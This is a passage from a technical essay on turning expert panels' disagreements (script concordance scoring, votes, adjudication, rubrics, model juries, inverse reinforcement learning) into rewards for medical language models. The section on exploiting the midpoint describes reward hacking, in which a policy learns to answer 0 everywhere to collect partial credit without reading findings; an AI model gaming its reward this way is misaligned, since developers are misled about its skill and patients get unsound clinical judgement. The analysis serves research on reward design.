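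With panels of twenty, the median student score was 69.1 against the residents' key, 67.1 against the less experienced physicians' key and 65.4 against the more experienced physicians' key. Peyrony and colleagues call these differences weak and suggest that schools could use junior panellists. But individual students' scores often changed more than the medians did. Switching from the residents' key to the more experienced physicians' key lowered scores by 3.7 points on average, and for most students the change was between a loss of 11.5 points and a gain of 4. The test was also not very reliable, with an alpha between 0.43 and 0.53, and students who had already worked in a cardiology or emergency department did no better than the others.

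When the scores are used as a reward, a test-taker's total matters less than which answer the panel favors most on each question. Two panels could give the same students nearly identical totals and still disagree about the best answer to several questions. Policies trained on the two panels' scoring keys would learn different answers to those questions.

### Three objections

The most serious criticism of aggregate scoring came from Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*. They reviewed the published studies, re-analysed one set of results, and concluded that they could not recommend the method.

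Their first objection is that the scoring method produces logically inconsistent keys. Suppose six panellists say that a finding makes a diagnosis more likely (+1), three say it makes it less likely (−1) and one says it makes no difference (0). These answers earn credits of 1, 0.5 and 0.17 respectively. A student who answers −1 gets three times as much credit as one who answers 0, although 0 is closer to the majority's answer. The finding can't make the same diagnosis both more and less likely, so the key must be giving credit for at least one wrong answer.

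This objection is weaker for treatments. If a finding raises the risks of both stroke and bleeding, one clinician may reasonably see it as a reason to restart the anticoagulant sooner and another as a reason to wait. A key that credits +1 and −1 but not 0 could then be right. But the formula uses only the counts, so it treats both kinds of question alike.

The second objection is that the panel can make errors. Lineberry and colleagues found that reliability studies had generally ignored variation between panels, between panellists, and within one person who takes the test twice, and had relied on alpha instead. But alpha is calculated with a fixed key, so it can be high even if a second panel, or the same panel a month later, would produce a different key. This gap is serious because pathologists agree poorly with their own earlier readings. If the panellist who answered −1 in the invented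 item would not repeat that answer, test-takers who choose −1 get 0.2 credit for matching a slip.

Their third objection is that answers near the middle of the scale score higher on average than answers at the ends. Panellists' answers tend to cluster, and 0 is at most two steps from any cluster, while −2 can be four steps away. In the results that Lineberry and colleagues re-analysed, examinees could have raised their scores sharply by never choosing −2 or +2. Answering 0 to every question would have beaten most of the actual examinees.

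### Answering 0 to everything

Lubarsky and colleagues, who include some of the test's defenders, replied in 2018 that the re-analysed test had a panel of only eight, which could well exaggerate the problem because errors in the key lower the scores of examinees who know the subject. They repeated the calculation on three published tests with panels of 16 to 42 members.

| Test | Average examinee | Always answering 0 | Random guessing | Questions with 0 as the modal answer |
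|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 | 24% |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 | 29% |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 27% |

Answering 0 to every question no longer scored higher than the average examinee, but it scored 9 to 17 points higher than guessing. In radiation oncology it also scored slightly higher than the medical students' average of 51.6. If the pass mark were two standard deviations below the mean, which is common, someone could have passed two of the three tests by answering 0 throughout without reading the questions. Lubarsky and colleagues accept that this is a significant threat to the test's validity.

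They also make some fair points in its defence. They found no sign that anyone was using the trick. Students, residents and panellists all chose 0 between 21% and 31% of the time. They also point out that every kind of exam rewards some test-taking tricks, and that examiners can design against them. They propose limiting the number of questions whose modal answer is 0. The radiation oncology test had 22 such questions. When they removed these one at a time, the score for answering 0 throughout fell below the two-standard-deviation pass mark once six were left, and alpha fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. See, Tan and Lim studied people who avoid the ends of the scale, and found that the advantage of doing so disappeared when half the questions had −2 or +2 as the modal answer. Peyrony and colleagues balanced their test for the same reason.

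Lubarsky and colleagues acknowledge that the repair has a drawback. Doctors constantly have to recognise findings that don't matter, and the questions with 0 as the modal answer test this skill.

In *The script concordance test*, a commentary published alongside the study, Custers (2018) doubted that the repair would last, because students would notice that 0 was rarely the best answer and learn to avoid it. He also thought students were less likely to answer 0 throughout than to put 0 only when they were unsure, which would raise their scores further.

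Custers's deeper objection was that giving the most credit to the most popular answer is a mild form of the fallacy that what most people believe is true. The panellists don't have to explain or defend their answers, so a student who sides with the minority loses marks without learning why. He called it an ethical problem to deny students credit for an answer that some experts endorse, and would use the test only for teaching. The objection also applies to a reward, because without the panellists' reasons a developer can't tell which of their disagreements are legitimate.

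### Why partial credit does not preserve a range of answers

A developer might hope that a policy paid 0.6 for plan B and 0.4 for plan C would go on recommending them some of the time. It would not, and the proof is short. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $k$. Its expected credit is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_k \pi_k c_k \;\le\; \max_k c_k \sum_k \pi_k = 1,$$

because the modal answer has a credit of 1 and the probabilities sum to 1. The two sides are equal only if $\pi_k = 0$ for every answer with a credit below 1. So when one answer is the most popular, the policy earns the most by always giving it.

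A policy that copied the panel's spread of answers would average $\sum_k p_k^2 / p_{\text{mode}}$, where $p_k$ is the share of panellists who chose $k$. That is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 on the stroke question and 0.38/0.5 = 0.76 on the choice between the four plans, both lower than the score of 1 for always giving the modal answer.

Training moves the policy in this direction from the start. For a policy that chooses among the answers with adjustable scores (the usual softmax form), the expected credit changes with the score of answer $k$ at the rate

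$$\pi_k\,(c_k - J).$$

An answer therefore becomes more common only if its credit is above the policy's current average. On the stroke question, a policy that picks all five answers equally often averages 0.4. The credit for +1 is above that average, the credits for 0 and +2 equal it, and those for the two negative answers are below it. Once +1 becomes more common, the average rises above the credit for every other answer and stays there.

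The proof assumes only that each answer has a fixed score, so it covers all five rules that Goos and colleagues compared, and any more generous version that still gives one answer the highest score. If two answers tie for the highest score, every mixture of them earns the maximum reward, but the policy can still drift to one of them. A reward can keep the policy at a particular mixture only if it depends on how often the policy gives each answer, as rewards for matching the panel's distribution do.

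None of this is a fault in the exam, because a student gives only one answer per question and aggregate scoring was not designed to make students reproduce the panel's full spread of answers.

GRPO also removes most of the apparent generosity of partial credit. In the earlier group of eight traces, with five for plan A, two for B and one for C, the three plans score as follows after standardisation.

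| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate credit (1, 0.6, 0.4) | +0.75 | −0.96 | −1.82 |
| R-AIRL log-odds (0, −0.85, −1.39) | +0.74 | −0.89 | −1.92 |
| Only the modal answer counts (1, 0, 0) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

Partial credit ends up very close to the log-odds, which seemed much harsher. Unlike the strict key, it ranks B above C, but it pushes both down. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would slow this. If that model chose A, B and C equally often, the formula from Cai and colleagues would give a final mixture of about 45%, 30% and 25% with a strong penalty ($\beta = 1$), but 98% for A with a weak one ($\beta = 0.1$). The first mixture happens to look like the panel's, but it depends on the penalty and the starting model as much as on the panel.

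### How a policy could exploit the midpoint

The proof assumes that the policy can identify the modal answer. When it can't, it has an incentive to choose the midpoint. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Suppose that the panel's counts from −2 to +2 are 0, 0, 3, 5, 2 on half the questions and the mirror image, 2, 5, 3, 0, 0, on the other half. Suppose also that the policy can detect that each finding matters but not in which direction. If it always answers +1, it scores 1 on half the questions and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.5. If it always answers 0, it scores 0.6 every time, although 0 is never the modal answer. If the policy assigns probability $q$ to the finding pointing upwards, its expected score from answering +1 is $q$, so +1 has a higher expected score than 0 only when $q$ exceeds 0.6.

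In GRPO, traces ending in 0 would then tend to score above their group's average while the policy was still learning. Training would reinforce whatever reasoning led to them, such as "a stroke two years ago doesn't change the timing". Once nearly every trace in a group ended in 0, their equal credits would provide no learning signal, and the policy could get stuck answering 0 before it had learned to read the findings.

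This example has no questions with 0 as the modal answer, so removing such questions would not help. Real keys are less extreme. When Lubarsky and colleagues removed all 22 questions with 0 as the modal answer from the radiation oncology test, answering 0 throughout still earned about 37% of the credit on the remaining questions, against about 63% for the average examinee. A capable policy would therefore have a good reason to do better than answer 0 throughout. Adding more questions with −2 or +2 as the modal answer would probably work better than removing questions, since few panellists choose 0 on those.

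The defenders' best argument, that real examinees don't use the trick, does not apply to a policy. A student takes the exam once and usually wants to be a good doctor, whereas a policy goes through thousands of updates that each favour whatever earned more credit. Custers's warning does apply. If a developer makes 0 rare in the key, the policy will learn that findings nearly always matter, which is a dangerous assumption for a doctor to make. A simple safeguard is to track how often the policy answers 0 and compare that with the panel's rate.

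Developers could already try this. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes a public set of script concordance questions among its 30 medical benchmarks, and supplies reward functions for all 30 in a format that reinforcement-learning software can use. It labels only eight of them as suitable for training, because those have separate training and test questions, and the script concordance set is not among the eight.

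### Ten language models take the test

Liam McCoy and colleagues gave the test to language models in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They assembled 750 questions from ten datasets. Nine had never been released, according to the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers during training. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who are fully trained specialists. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists scores for five of the ten models.

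| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 63.9 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Google) | 52.1 |

These models are all out of date now. At the time, the best matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All except GPT-4o are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. That training usually helps on medical exams. Here one reasoning model came first, but the other three in the table scored below GPT-4o.

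McCoy and colleagues found that the reasoning models overused −2 and +2, which they describe as overconfidence. They add that the models failed to leave a hypothesis unchanged when new information should not have affected it.

### How much of the overconfidence comes from the scoring

The scoring rule can't have produced the pattern itself, because how often a model answers +2 doesn't depend on how the answers are scored. But the rule may have made the pattern look more harmful than it was. On the invented stroke question, a model that answers +2 where most of the panel says +1 has the right direction but overstates its strength. It earns 0.4, the same as a model that answers that a past stroke has no bearing on the decision. A model that overstated one answer in five in this way would lose 12 points, about the gap between o3 and DeepSeek R1. Lineberry and colleagues had warned of this bias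 against people who readily use the ends of the scale.

The panels' standard of confidence also varies. On the tests that Lubarsky and colleagues analysed, panellists chose −2 or +2 in 18% of answers in neurology, 24% in radiation oncology and 32% in general surgery. The figure was 17% in Peyrony and colleagues' study. Custers points out that nobody has defined where "more likely" ends and "almost certain" begins. Some published labels also describe how likely the diagnosis now is, while the test is supposed to measure how much the finding changed that likelihood. Fournier and colleagues, for example, suggest "very likely" for +2 on diagnosis questions. If a finding raises the probability of a diagnosis from 90% to 92%, a literal reader could defend +2, but an experienced panellist would probably answer 0 or +1.

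It is harder to blame the scale when a model treats an irrelevant finding as important. If most of the panel answers 0 and the model answers +2, the model's answer implies an effect where most of the panel sees none, however anyone labels the steps. So the score probably exaggerates McCoy and colleagues' complaint about strength more than their complaint about relevance.

Rescoring the answers on a three-point scale would help to measure the difference. Merging +1 with +2 and −1 with −2 turns the stroke question's counts into one negative, two neutral and seven positive, so both +1 and +2 earn full credit. If the reasoning models caught up with GPT-4o under this rule, they had mostly been overstating effects in the right direction. If they stayed behind, they had been getting the direction wrong or reporting effects that weren't there. The human scores would need rescoring too, because a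 three-point scale raises everyone's expected score from guessing; on the neurology test, the score for random guessing rose from 35.9 to 50.9.

Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) wrote 787 items in the style of the script concordance test for *ER-Reason*, which has since been updated with newer models. They based the items on the records of 194 emergency patients. Two emergency physicians answered each item, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time. With so few panellists, there was no spread of votes to turn into partial credit, so Mehandru and colleagues scored the models with a weighted kappa that counts a one-step disagreement a quarter as heavily as a four-step one.

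Extended reasoning made almost no difference on this measure. GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 without it and 0.676 with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.662 without it and 0.652 with it. The reasoning models' large deficits against GPT-4o do not reappear here. This fits the idea that aggregate scoring had magnified them, but the support is weak because the models and questions changed along with the scoring rule.

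The newer models also differ in how often they give answers other than 0. With extended reasoning, Claude gave 737 such answers that the researchers could check against its ranking of the diagnoses, up from 418 without it. For GPT-5.2, the number fell slightly, from 354 to 323. The tendency to treat every finding as significant therefore seems to depend on how a model was trained, and not to follow automatically from longer reasoning.

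Weighted kappa also blocks the crudest midpoint trick without removing any questions. A model that answers 0 to everything gets a kappa of exactly zero, because its agreement with the physicians is no better than chance. But kappa describes a whole set of answers, so a developer would have to calculate it over a batch of cases and then decide how much credit to give each trace.

The low scores on script concordance contrast with results from other tests of clinical reasoning. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o1 model did better than physicians on published diagnostic puzzles, teaching cases and questions about managing patients. An early version, o1-preview, scored 58.2% on the script concordance questions, below the attending physicians. The other tests mainly score the final diagnosis or plan, whereas script concordance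 scores the size of each adjustment along the way against how a panel happens to use a five-point scale. A model can reach the right diagnosis while using that scale differently.

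## Votes, adjudication and rubrics as standards

Aggregate scoring gives partial credit to minority answers. Developers of medical AI more often reduce an expert panel's answers to one per case, either by counting votes or by having the experts talk until they agree. Some use a statistical model that records how uncertain the panel's answer is, and some replace the answer with a checklist.

### Majority vote

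Counting votes turns the five votes for restarting after one week (A), three for waiting four weeks (B) and two for closure (C) into the single label A. A has only half the votes, so a developer who required a majority would have to drop the case or ask an eleventh clinician. The label would be the same if all ten had chosen A, so anyone who keeps only the label can't tell a contested case from a settled one.

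Many panels are also much smaller than ten. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* describes panels of three experts as common. If the profession splits 50%, 30% and 20% between plans A, B and C, a random panel of three gives A a majority 50% of the time, B 22% and C 10%. In the other 18% of cases, all three clinicians choose different plans.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, work out what voted labels do to a test. If a share $p$ of experts chooses the majority answer, another expert from the same pool will match the label with probability $p$, so

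$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = p.$$

They checked this by scoring three radiologists against the majority label of five others on 500 chest X-rays. The three matched the label 95% of the time when the five had been nearly unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two. Random guessing would have matched 50%. For spotting devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists' F1 score (which combines missed findings and false alarms) fell from 0.98 on the clear images to 0.72 on the disputed ones. Four AI models stayed at about 0.76 throughout, so they overtook the radiologists only where the labels were least reliable. A reward for matching such labels would therefore give an expert little more than a guesser on the disputed images.

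### What discussion changes

In adjudication, experts who disagree discuss the case until they agree, or a senior colleague decides for them. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared discussion with voting on 1,958 retinal photographs from diabetes screening. Three retina specialists graded each photograph separately, then discussed every one they disagreed on. Judged by the grades they finally agreed on, a majority vote of their separate grades would have missed 11.9% of the photographs with moderate or worse disease, while the individual specialists missed 18% to 26%.

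Some of the changes corrected clear errors. Graders had mistaken dust on the lens for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and had overlooked real ones. Krause and colleagues also compared the agreed grades with the majority vote of three other ophthalmologists and looked for the cause of each difference. Missed microaneurysms explained 36% of the differences and image artefacts another 20%.

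Other changes were closer to agreements about definitions. The official scale is ambiguous in places, such as whether many haemorrhages in one photograph mean moderate or severe disease. The specialists resolved these ambiguities by adopting narrower definitions, and three other specialists might have chosen different ones.

The 11.9% doesn't separate corrected errors from conformity, because the agreed grades are themselves the standard. The AI model that Krause and colleagues trained provides better evidence. Sharper images barely improved its detection of mild or worse disease when it was scored against the voted grades. Against the agreed grades, sharper images raised the chance that it ranked a diseased photograph above a healthy one from 95.2% to 98.4%. Microaneurysms are easier to see in sharper images, so the discussions had probably found real lesions that the vote missed. However,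 Krause and colleagues also tuned the model on grades from the same kind of discussion, which weakens this evidence.

### Disagreements that discussion doesn't resolve

Krause and colleagues required full agreement, but Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues let disagreements stand if they remained after three rounds of review. For *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), they asked 36 sleep technologists, in panels of three, to assign a sleep stage to each 30-second segment of twelve patients' overnight recordings. The panels disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments (44%). In each round, one panel member reviewed the disputed segments, chose a stage again and cited a rule from the scoring guideline. After the third round, 1,667 segments were still in dispute (37% of the original disagreements and 16% of all segments).

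The best predictor of an unresolved dispute was what the experts disagreed about. When only some of them cited slow-wave activity, a pattern of deep sleep, the odds of no resolution were about 170 times as high, with other factors held equal. A panel of mixed experience multiplied the odds by only 1.8. Developers can therefore use the cited rules to locate a dispute even when nobody changes their mind.

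It is harder to tell why the other 63% were resolved. The most dominant and seemingly most expert members had swayed the discussion in face-to-face trial sessions, so Schaekermann and colleagues hid everyone's identity in the main study. But the screen still showed how many colleagues had chosen each stage. The arguments may have persuaded some technologists, while others may have joined the majority. A comparison group that saw the votes without the arguments would have helped to separate these two effects.

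The changes were large enough to matter to patients. The share of the night scored as REM sleep, which doctors use in diagnosing several brain disorders, changed by −7.5 to +1.4 percentage points and fell on average. The technologists trusted the revised scores more, but there was no independent measure of the true sleep stage to confirm that those scores were more accurate.

For the gut bleed, discussion could correct a clinician who had misread the endoscopy report. It could also lead all ten to compromise on two weeks, which none of them had thought best. The final label would not show which had happened. A developer who uses adjudication should therefore keep the original votes and the reason for each change, and mark unresolved cases as unresolved.

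Letting one senior doctor decide is quicker, and it can still leave a record of the disagreement. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a haematologist settled disputes between two annotators about patients with a blood cancer, and noted whether each disagreement would have changed the patient's care. But only the haematologist's answer entered the standard. Elangovan and colleagues argue that such a label is just one more expert's opinion, since another adjudicator might have chosen differently.

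Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested this in *Beyond Majority Vote* by sending some passages from chatbots' medical answers to two adjudicators. Pairs of medical experts agreed on whether a passage contained an error in 81% of 114 cases, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05. Alpha was low partly because both experts so often said "error", but they still disagreed on 22 passages.

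### Keeping the uncertainty in the label

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) treats a panel's answers as evidence about a wider distribution of opinion. A statistical model draws many distributions consistent with the answers, and the developer scores the AI system against each one. A reliability setting controls how far the drawn distributions can differ from the recorded answers.

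For the ten clinicians, one version of this method draws the shares of A, B and C from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions:

$$(\lambda_A, \lambda_B, \lambda_C) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(5, 3, 2).$$

Plan A has the largest share in 72% of draws, B in 20% and C in 8%. If the developer trusted each vote ten times as much, the parameters would be 50, 30 and 20, and A would come first in about 99% of draws. More trust, or more clinicians, reduces the doubt about which plan is most popular but doesn't resolve the disagreement, because in a typical draw half the profession still supports B or C. The developer needs to keep both the probability that A comes first and the size of the split.

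Stutz and colleagues applied the approach to photographs of skin conditions, for which several dermatologists had each ranked possible diagnoses from a list of 419. In at least a quarter of cases, the leading diagnosis changed noticeably often between draws. In one example with six dermatologists, the two leading candidates were hemangioma (a usually harmless growth of blood vessels) and melanoma (a dangerous cancer), so a single label would have omitted one of them.

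The uncertainty also affected the scores of AI systems. One classifier's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. When Stutz and colleagues required a classifier's top two or three diagnoses to match the panel's top two or three, instead of just to include the panel's first, all four classifiers scored much lower and their ranking changed. A developer's choice of model could therefore depend on whether the standard includes the panel's second and third choices.

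Two dermatologists who reviewed the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and little of it to mistakes. The review was informal, but it supports keeping the range of expert opinion. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) measured another problem with discarding it. Conformal prediction outputs a set of diagnoses large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Sets calibrated on voted labels for a 72% rate fell short by 10% on average when tested against the experts' own diagnoses.

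Using the probabilities of 72%, 20% and 8% as rewards in the gut-bleed case would still favour always choosing A, as partial credit does.

### Live votes at St. Gallen

The most popular answer is much less uncertain when dozens of people vote. Every two years, specialists at the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference vote on treatment questions that the evidence doesn't settle. Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, 2026) gave 81 questions from the 2025 conference to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, all now superseded. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question. The models matched the panel's first choice on 54% to 64% of questions. On the 66 questions with at least three options, they chose one of the panel's top two answers 77% to 89% of the time.

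Random guessing would pick one of the top two choices about half the time on those 66 questions, so the higher figures are less impressive than they look. The table shows the same comparison for first choices, with the four models combined.

| Options in the question | Matched the panel's first choice (%) | Expected from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 66.1 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 25.0 |
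| 5 or more | 42.6 | 18.8 |

On two-option questions, the models' lead over guessing was not statistically significant.

Agreement depended strongly on how united the panel was. Oseledchyk and colleagues measured this as

$$S = 100 \times \frac{p_{\max} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the share of experts who chose the most popular answer and $k$ is the number of options. A unanimous panel scores 100, and the ten clinicians, with four plans to choose from, score 33. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a match by 1.04, so 25 points multiplied them by about 2.7. The models matched the first choice less than half the time where consensus was weak, and 75% to 100% of the time where the panel was nearly unanimous.

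Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude that the models amplify the prevailing evidence and do poorly where it is contested. That may be true, but human experts would show a similar pattern, because fewer of them match the most popular answer when the panel is split. *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation* (Pan, Duan and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison between models and experts on 139 questions from the same conference. The most popular answer received 62% of the votes on average, so a randomly chosen panellist would match it 62% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 matched it 63% of the time.

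A breast cancer specialist on Oseledchyk's team reviewed the 40 questions on which at most two of the four models had matched the panel. On 18, the models had missed or misread evidence. In seven scenarios about one class of drug, for example, none of them cited a major trial. On 14 questions, the specialist judged their answers defensible, and on the other eight, the models had made a good point that the panel had underweighted. A reward based on the panel's first choice would have penalised the models on all 40. One reviewer's judgement is weak evidence, but it suggests that more than half of the penalties would have been for reasonable answers.

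### Checklists instead of answers

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, so it can reward good reasoning without naming one right plan. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models using a separate rubric for each question. A judge model checks the response against the rubric, and the results combine into a reward. Their best version improved HealthBench scores by up to 31%, in relative terms, over training on a judge's single overall rating. Rubrics also helped smaller judge models score responses better.

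Clinicians' disagreements can shape a rubric before grading starts. Every argument for B fails under the criterion "restarts within two weeks", but arguments for either A or B can pass under "gives a restart date and justifies it". Clinicians who accept the same criteria may still weight them differently, as in this invented example.

| Criterion | Points from a clinician who fears a stroke most | Points from a clinician who fears a bleed most |
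|---|---|---|
| Compares the risks of a stroke and another bleed | 4 | 4 |
| Keeps the time without the drug short | 5 | 1 |
| Gives the bleeding site time to heal | 1 | 5 |
| Raises the dose above the usual one | −10 | −10 |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that HealthBench divides the points a response earns, including any penalties, by the total positive points available. Suppose a trace for A meets the first two criteria and a trace for B meets the first and third. A scores 0.9 and B 0.5 on the stroke-fearing clinician's rubric, and the scores are reversed on the other clinician's. Averaging the weights treats the two plans equally, giving both traces 0.7. But the judge might accept that a trace proposing two weeks meets all three positive criteria and give it a score of 1. The reward would then favour a plan that none of the ten clinicians chose.

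Grading adds more disagreement, since the physicians in HealthBench often differed over whether a response had met a criterion. Judge models also make errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that they can give a response high marks for information it doesn't contain. Correcting such a mark can move a trace's score from above its group's average to below it, so that GRPO discourages the trace instead of reinforcing it. The final score doesn't show whether two traces scored differently because of a criterion, a weight or a grading error. To find out, a developer has to keep the marks for each criterion and know who set the weights.

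### Juries of models

Developers sometimes average the scores of several judge models, together called a jury. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, compared its jury's scores with clinicians' scores for answers to patients' questions and for clinical notes. It used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians.

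The jury seems to agree with clinicians better than they agree among themselves, but the two figures measure different things. *MedHELM* compared the jury with the clinicians' average and compared the clinicians with each other in pairs. An average is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. For two raters with standardised scores, the intraclass correlation is $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is their ordinary correlation, so 0.43 implies an $r$ of about 0.27. If every pair of clinicians correlates equally, one clinician's correlation with the average of $n$ colleagues is

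$$r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}.$$

With two colleagues, this is about 0.34, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.5. A typical clinician would therefore probably have done at least as well as the jury on the test used to evaluate it.

Even if a fair comparison favoured the jury, it would not prove that the jury had better judgement. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten models judged whether summaries contained particular facts. Their kappa with a majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. There is usually a right answer to whether a summary contains a fact, so agreement with the majority is reasonable evidence of accuracy on that task. In the gut bleed case, a judge that always agreed with the majority would mark down the five clinicians who chose B or C without finding a fault in their reasoning.

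Models can also be consistent when they disagree with experts. Pan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 each St. Gallen question at least five times. It gave its usual answer 90% of the time on questions where that answer matched the panel's first choice, and about 81% of the time where it didn't. Repeated answers from one model are not separate opinions, so this consistency is weak evidence of which answer is better.

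Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, make the same distinction. They repeated a survey of 24 experts on the future of pathology, using five runs of each model in place of the panel. Every model reached consensus on more of the 180 questions than the experts did. The models' answers came closer to the experts' when the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. This may partly be a statistical effect, because a test is less likely to find a difference between groups when the answers within them vary more.

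## Inferring one reward or several from many demonstrators

A majority label or an adjudicated answer records what a panel decided, but not why its members differed. Inverse reinforcement learning can build an explanation of the disagreement into the reward. If one clinician restarts a patient's anticoagulant after a week and another waits four weeks, the developer can assume that they have different goals, that one is less skilled, or both. The reward inferred from the same choices depends on which assumption the developer makes.

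Two additions to the maximum-entropy formula cover all of these assumptions. Clinician $k$, facing case $x$, chooses option $y$ with probability

$$P_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(c_k R_k(x,y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(c_k R_k(x,y')\right)}.$$

The reward $R_k$ describes what the clinician is trying to achieve, and $c_k$ measures how consistently the clinician picks the better option. At $c_k = 0$ the clinician chooses at random, and at high $c_k$ the clinician almost always takes the option with the highest reward.

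| Assumption about the clinicians | Reward | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, same skill | One $R$ for everyone | One $c$ for everyone |
| Same goal, unequal skill | One $R$ for everyone | A separate $c_k$ for each |
| A few different goals | One $R$ for each group | Usually one $c$ for everyone |
| Individual but related goals | A separate $R_k$ for each, from a common distribution | A separate $c_k$ for each |
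| Same goal, but some clinicians get it backwards | One $R$ for everyone | A separate $c_k$, which can be negative |

Computer scientists have tried most of these models on simulated grids, robots and cars, where an expert makes a series of decisions. Each decision starts from a state (for a doctor, the patient's condition), and the chosen action affects which state is likely to come next.

### One goal, unequal skill

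A developer who already knows which demonstrators are better can use that knowledge directly. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, look for a reward that reproduces a given ranking. If $\mu_i$ lists how much of each relevant feature demonstrator $i$'s behaviour produces, they look for weights $w$ such that

$$w \cdot \mu_i < w \cdot \mu_j \quad \text{whenever } j \text{ ranks above } i,$$

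and they make the gaps between ranks as wide as they can.

Weaker demonstrators are useful because an expert's behaviour reveals only part of the reward. If an expert always chooses A, the developer can't tell whether B is slightly worse than A or as bad as plan D, a double dose on the day of the bleed. But if one weaker clinician chooses B, another chooses D, and the developer knows that the first ranks higher, the developer can infer that B is better than D. On a simulated grid, this method did at least 20% better than one that learned from the expert alone. Castro and colleagues also applied it to the GPS records of taxi drivers in Hangzhou, ranking drivers higher the less of the day they spent without a passenger.

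Clinicians have no equally simple score. Ranking them by patients' outcomes would penalise those who treat sicker patients, and ranking them by agreement with the majority would place B's supporters below A's before any learning began.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, replace the ranking with numbers. They assume that one expert is optimal and that the developer knows a limit $\xi_i$ on how much worse each of the others does. They then work out the whole set of rewards that fit. In their two-state example, the optimal expert takes one action and a weaker expert takes another. Writing A and B for those actions, the reward must satisfy

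$$0 \le R(A) - R(B) \le \xi.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, B could be worse than A by up to 1 based on the optimal expert's choice alone. If the developer also knows that the clinician who chose B performs within 0.2 of the best, B can be at most 0.2 worse. The weaker expert's choice therefore rules out a very low reward for B, which R-AIRL's good and bad labels do not do. An expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no further constraint. Plan D, which nobody chose, could still receive a very low reward.

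This precision can require more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the set is never easier than with a single expert, and can be much harder when the weaker experts vary their actions at random. The assumptions are a bigger obstacle in medicine, because someone has to say which clinician is optimal, and clinicians often disagree about whether that is A or B.

### Sorting clinicians into groups with different goals

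Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, drop the assumption of a shared goal. They assume a fixed number $K$ of rewards, each followed by some share of the demonstrators, without knowing who follows which. If $\rho_j$ is the share that follows reward $j$, and $\xi_i$ now stands for everything that demonstrator $i$ did, the probability of all the data is

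$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho_j \prod_{(s,a) \in \xi_i} \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that someone with reward $j$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. They fit this by expectation-maximisation, which alternates two steps. The E step calculates the probability $z_{ij}$ that demonstrator $i$ belongs to group $j$, given the current rewards. The M step then refits each group's share and reward, counting each demonstrator in proportion to $z_{ij}$:

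$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{(s,a) \in \xi_i} \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s)}{\sum_{l} \rho_l \prod_{(s,a) \in \xi_i} \pi_{\theta_l}(a \mid s)}, \qquad \rho_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{ij}.$$

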